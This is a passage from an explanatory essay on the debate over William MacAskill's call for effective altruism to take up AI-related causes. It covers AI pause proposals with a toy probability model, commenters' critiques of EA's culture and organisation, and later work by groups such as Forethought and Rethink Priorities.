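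$$f(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{2^{\,1 + x/10}}$$

| Length of pause | One problem | All four of four such problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% |
| 20 years | 88% | 59% |

With one problem, the first decade adds twice as much as the second, but with four, the second adds slightly more. The example assumes that solving only three of the four is worth nothing. If partial success preserves much of the value, as it might with AI welfare, short delays look better again.

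In the 2026 interview, MacAskill called the pause proposals he had seen counterproductive. He argued that a ban on training would let companies keep stockpiling chips, so AI could advance even faster once somebody broke the ban. He preferred less burdensome demands, such as making companies state what their AI is meant to do and prove that it complies. He did support tracking the world's computing power and preparing for an agreement between the United States and China.

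In April 2026 Michael Dickens asked why MacAskill, who favoured a pause once AI reached human level, did not count such preparations among his top priorities. Dickens had a point by MacAskill's own standards, because the work is neglected and the other causes would all benefit from more time. By the autumn the work also looked more feasible, as Amodei and other AI leaders were calling for slower development.

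### Is EA the right home for these problems?

Raymond D, who works on gradual disempowerment, worried about how people in EA would approach the subject. They tend to think about individuals and the consequences of actions, but some of these problems concern how cultures and institutions change. He would not press a button to double the number of people in these fields if all the newcomers leaned towards consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally. Even reasonable newcomers could distort a small field if they all made the same assumptions.

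Although MacAskill didn't want EA to be the only community doing this work, he argued that almost nobody else was doing it, and that early alignment research had been valuable even though nearly everyone involved came from EA or the rationalist community. But some of the causes are less neglected than others. Commenters pointed out that AI ethicists were already studying AI's effects on democracy, and that several organisations worked on protecting democracy in general. EA would add less to work on democracy than to work on AI welfare, and in both areas it would do well to recruit people who disagree with its usual assumptions.

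### New ideas, good works or better organisation

Nick Laing liked MacAskill's direction but thought he had judged EA too much by its ideas. Laing argued that new ideas come in bursts, and that people can put the old ones into practice during quieter periods. He pointed to progress against factory farming, new charities with multi-million-dollar budgets, and the $310 million that GiveWell had raised in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy. Chris Leong, who runs AI safety programmes, replied that a movement can fail at the most important things even if it succeeds at many small ones. MacAskill said he had not meant to assess EA as a whole.

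Charlie Guthmann, a former organiser of Northwestern University's EA group, thought EA overvalued thinkers and rich people and undervalued organisers. He thought most members learn little more that helps their careers after a few years, so he suggested giving them other reasons to stay, such as buildings, rituals and art. He noted that EA did not even have a storefront in Chicago, one of the richest cities in the world. He also wanted members to have a formal way to hold leaders to account, which he said they still lacked after FTX.

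In the model's terms, both MacAskill and Guthmann want to raise *A*, since it includes institutions as well as knowledge. But in his essay MacAskill writes much more about what EA should discuss, such as AI-enabled coups, than about who should be able to overrule its leaders, and more discussion would not give Guthmann the vote he wants.

### What people have taken up since

Longtermists' interests have moved in MacAskill's direction. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) observed that they now pay much more attention to dangers that would not kill everyone, such as extreme concentration of power. She thought they might be responding to better prospects for alignment, the speed of AI progress and worries about the US government. But she found social explanations plausible too, so she was unsure how much the shift should change her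 own mind.

Teaching has changed less visibly. When MacAskill wrote, BlueDot's course on AGI strategy already had AI-enabled coups on its reading list, but he wanted the course to go much further. Leong had earlier proposed, in *CEA Should Invest in Helping Altruists Navigate Advanced AI*, a separate course on advanced AI alongside CEA's introductory one that would also consider the possibility of an AI bubble. This would let interested students study AGI without requiring it of those who came for global health. MacAskill's introduction to EA, *Doing Good Better*, is used in many student courses, but its tenth-anniversary edition mainly updates the facts and adds a preface.

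Money was not the first obstacle to building these fields. In October 2025 Eli Rose invited applications to his team at Open Philanthropy for grants to do so, and said the team was open to funding more such projects than were applying. In December Aldred was considering a grant programme for work on AI and philosophy. This fits MacAskill's worry that the fields lack organisations and people ready to start them.

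Some organisations are working on these causes. Forethought has worked on AI character, deals with AI systems and the design of an international AGI project, and in 2026 it published ideas for AI tools that would help people understand events and coordinate. Sentient Futures took applications for a project incubator until January 2026. Nobody has published a count of people in EA who work mainly on the new causes, so there is no way to check progress towards MacAskill's 15 per cent.

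Rethink Priorities plans to expand its global health, animal welfare and cause-comparison teams in 2027, partly to work on priorities that advanced AI is creating. If it does, researchers working on two of EA's oldest causes will treat AI much as MacAskill suggested, as a change in the world that affects their own work.
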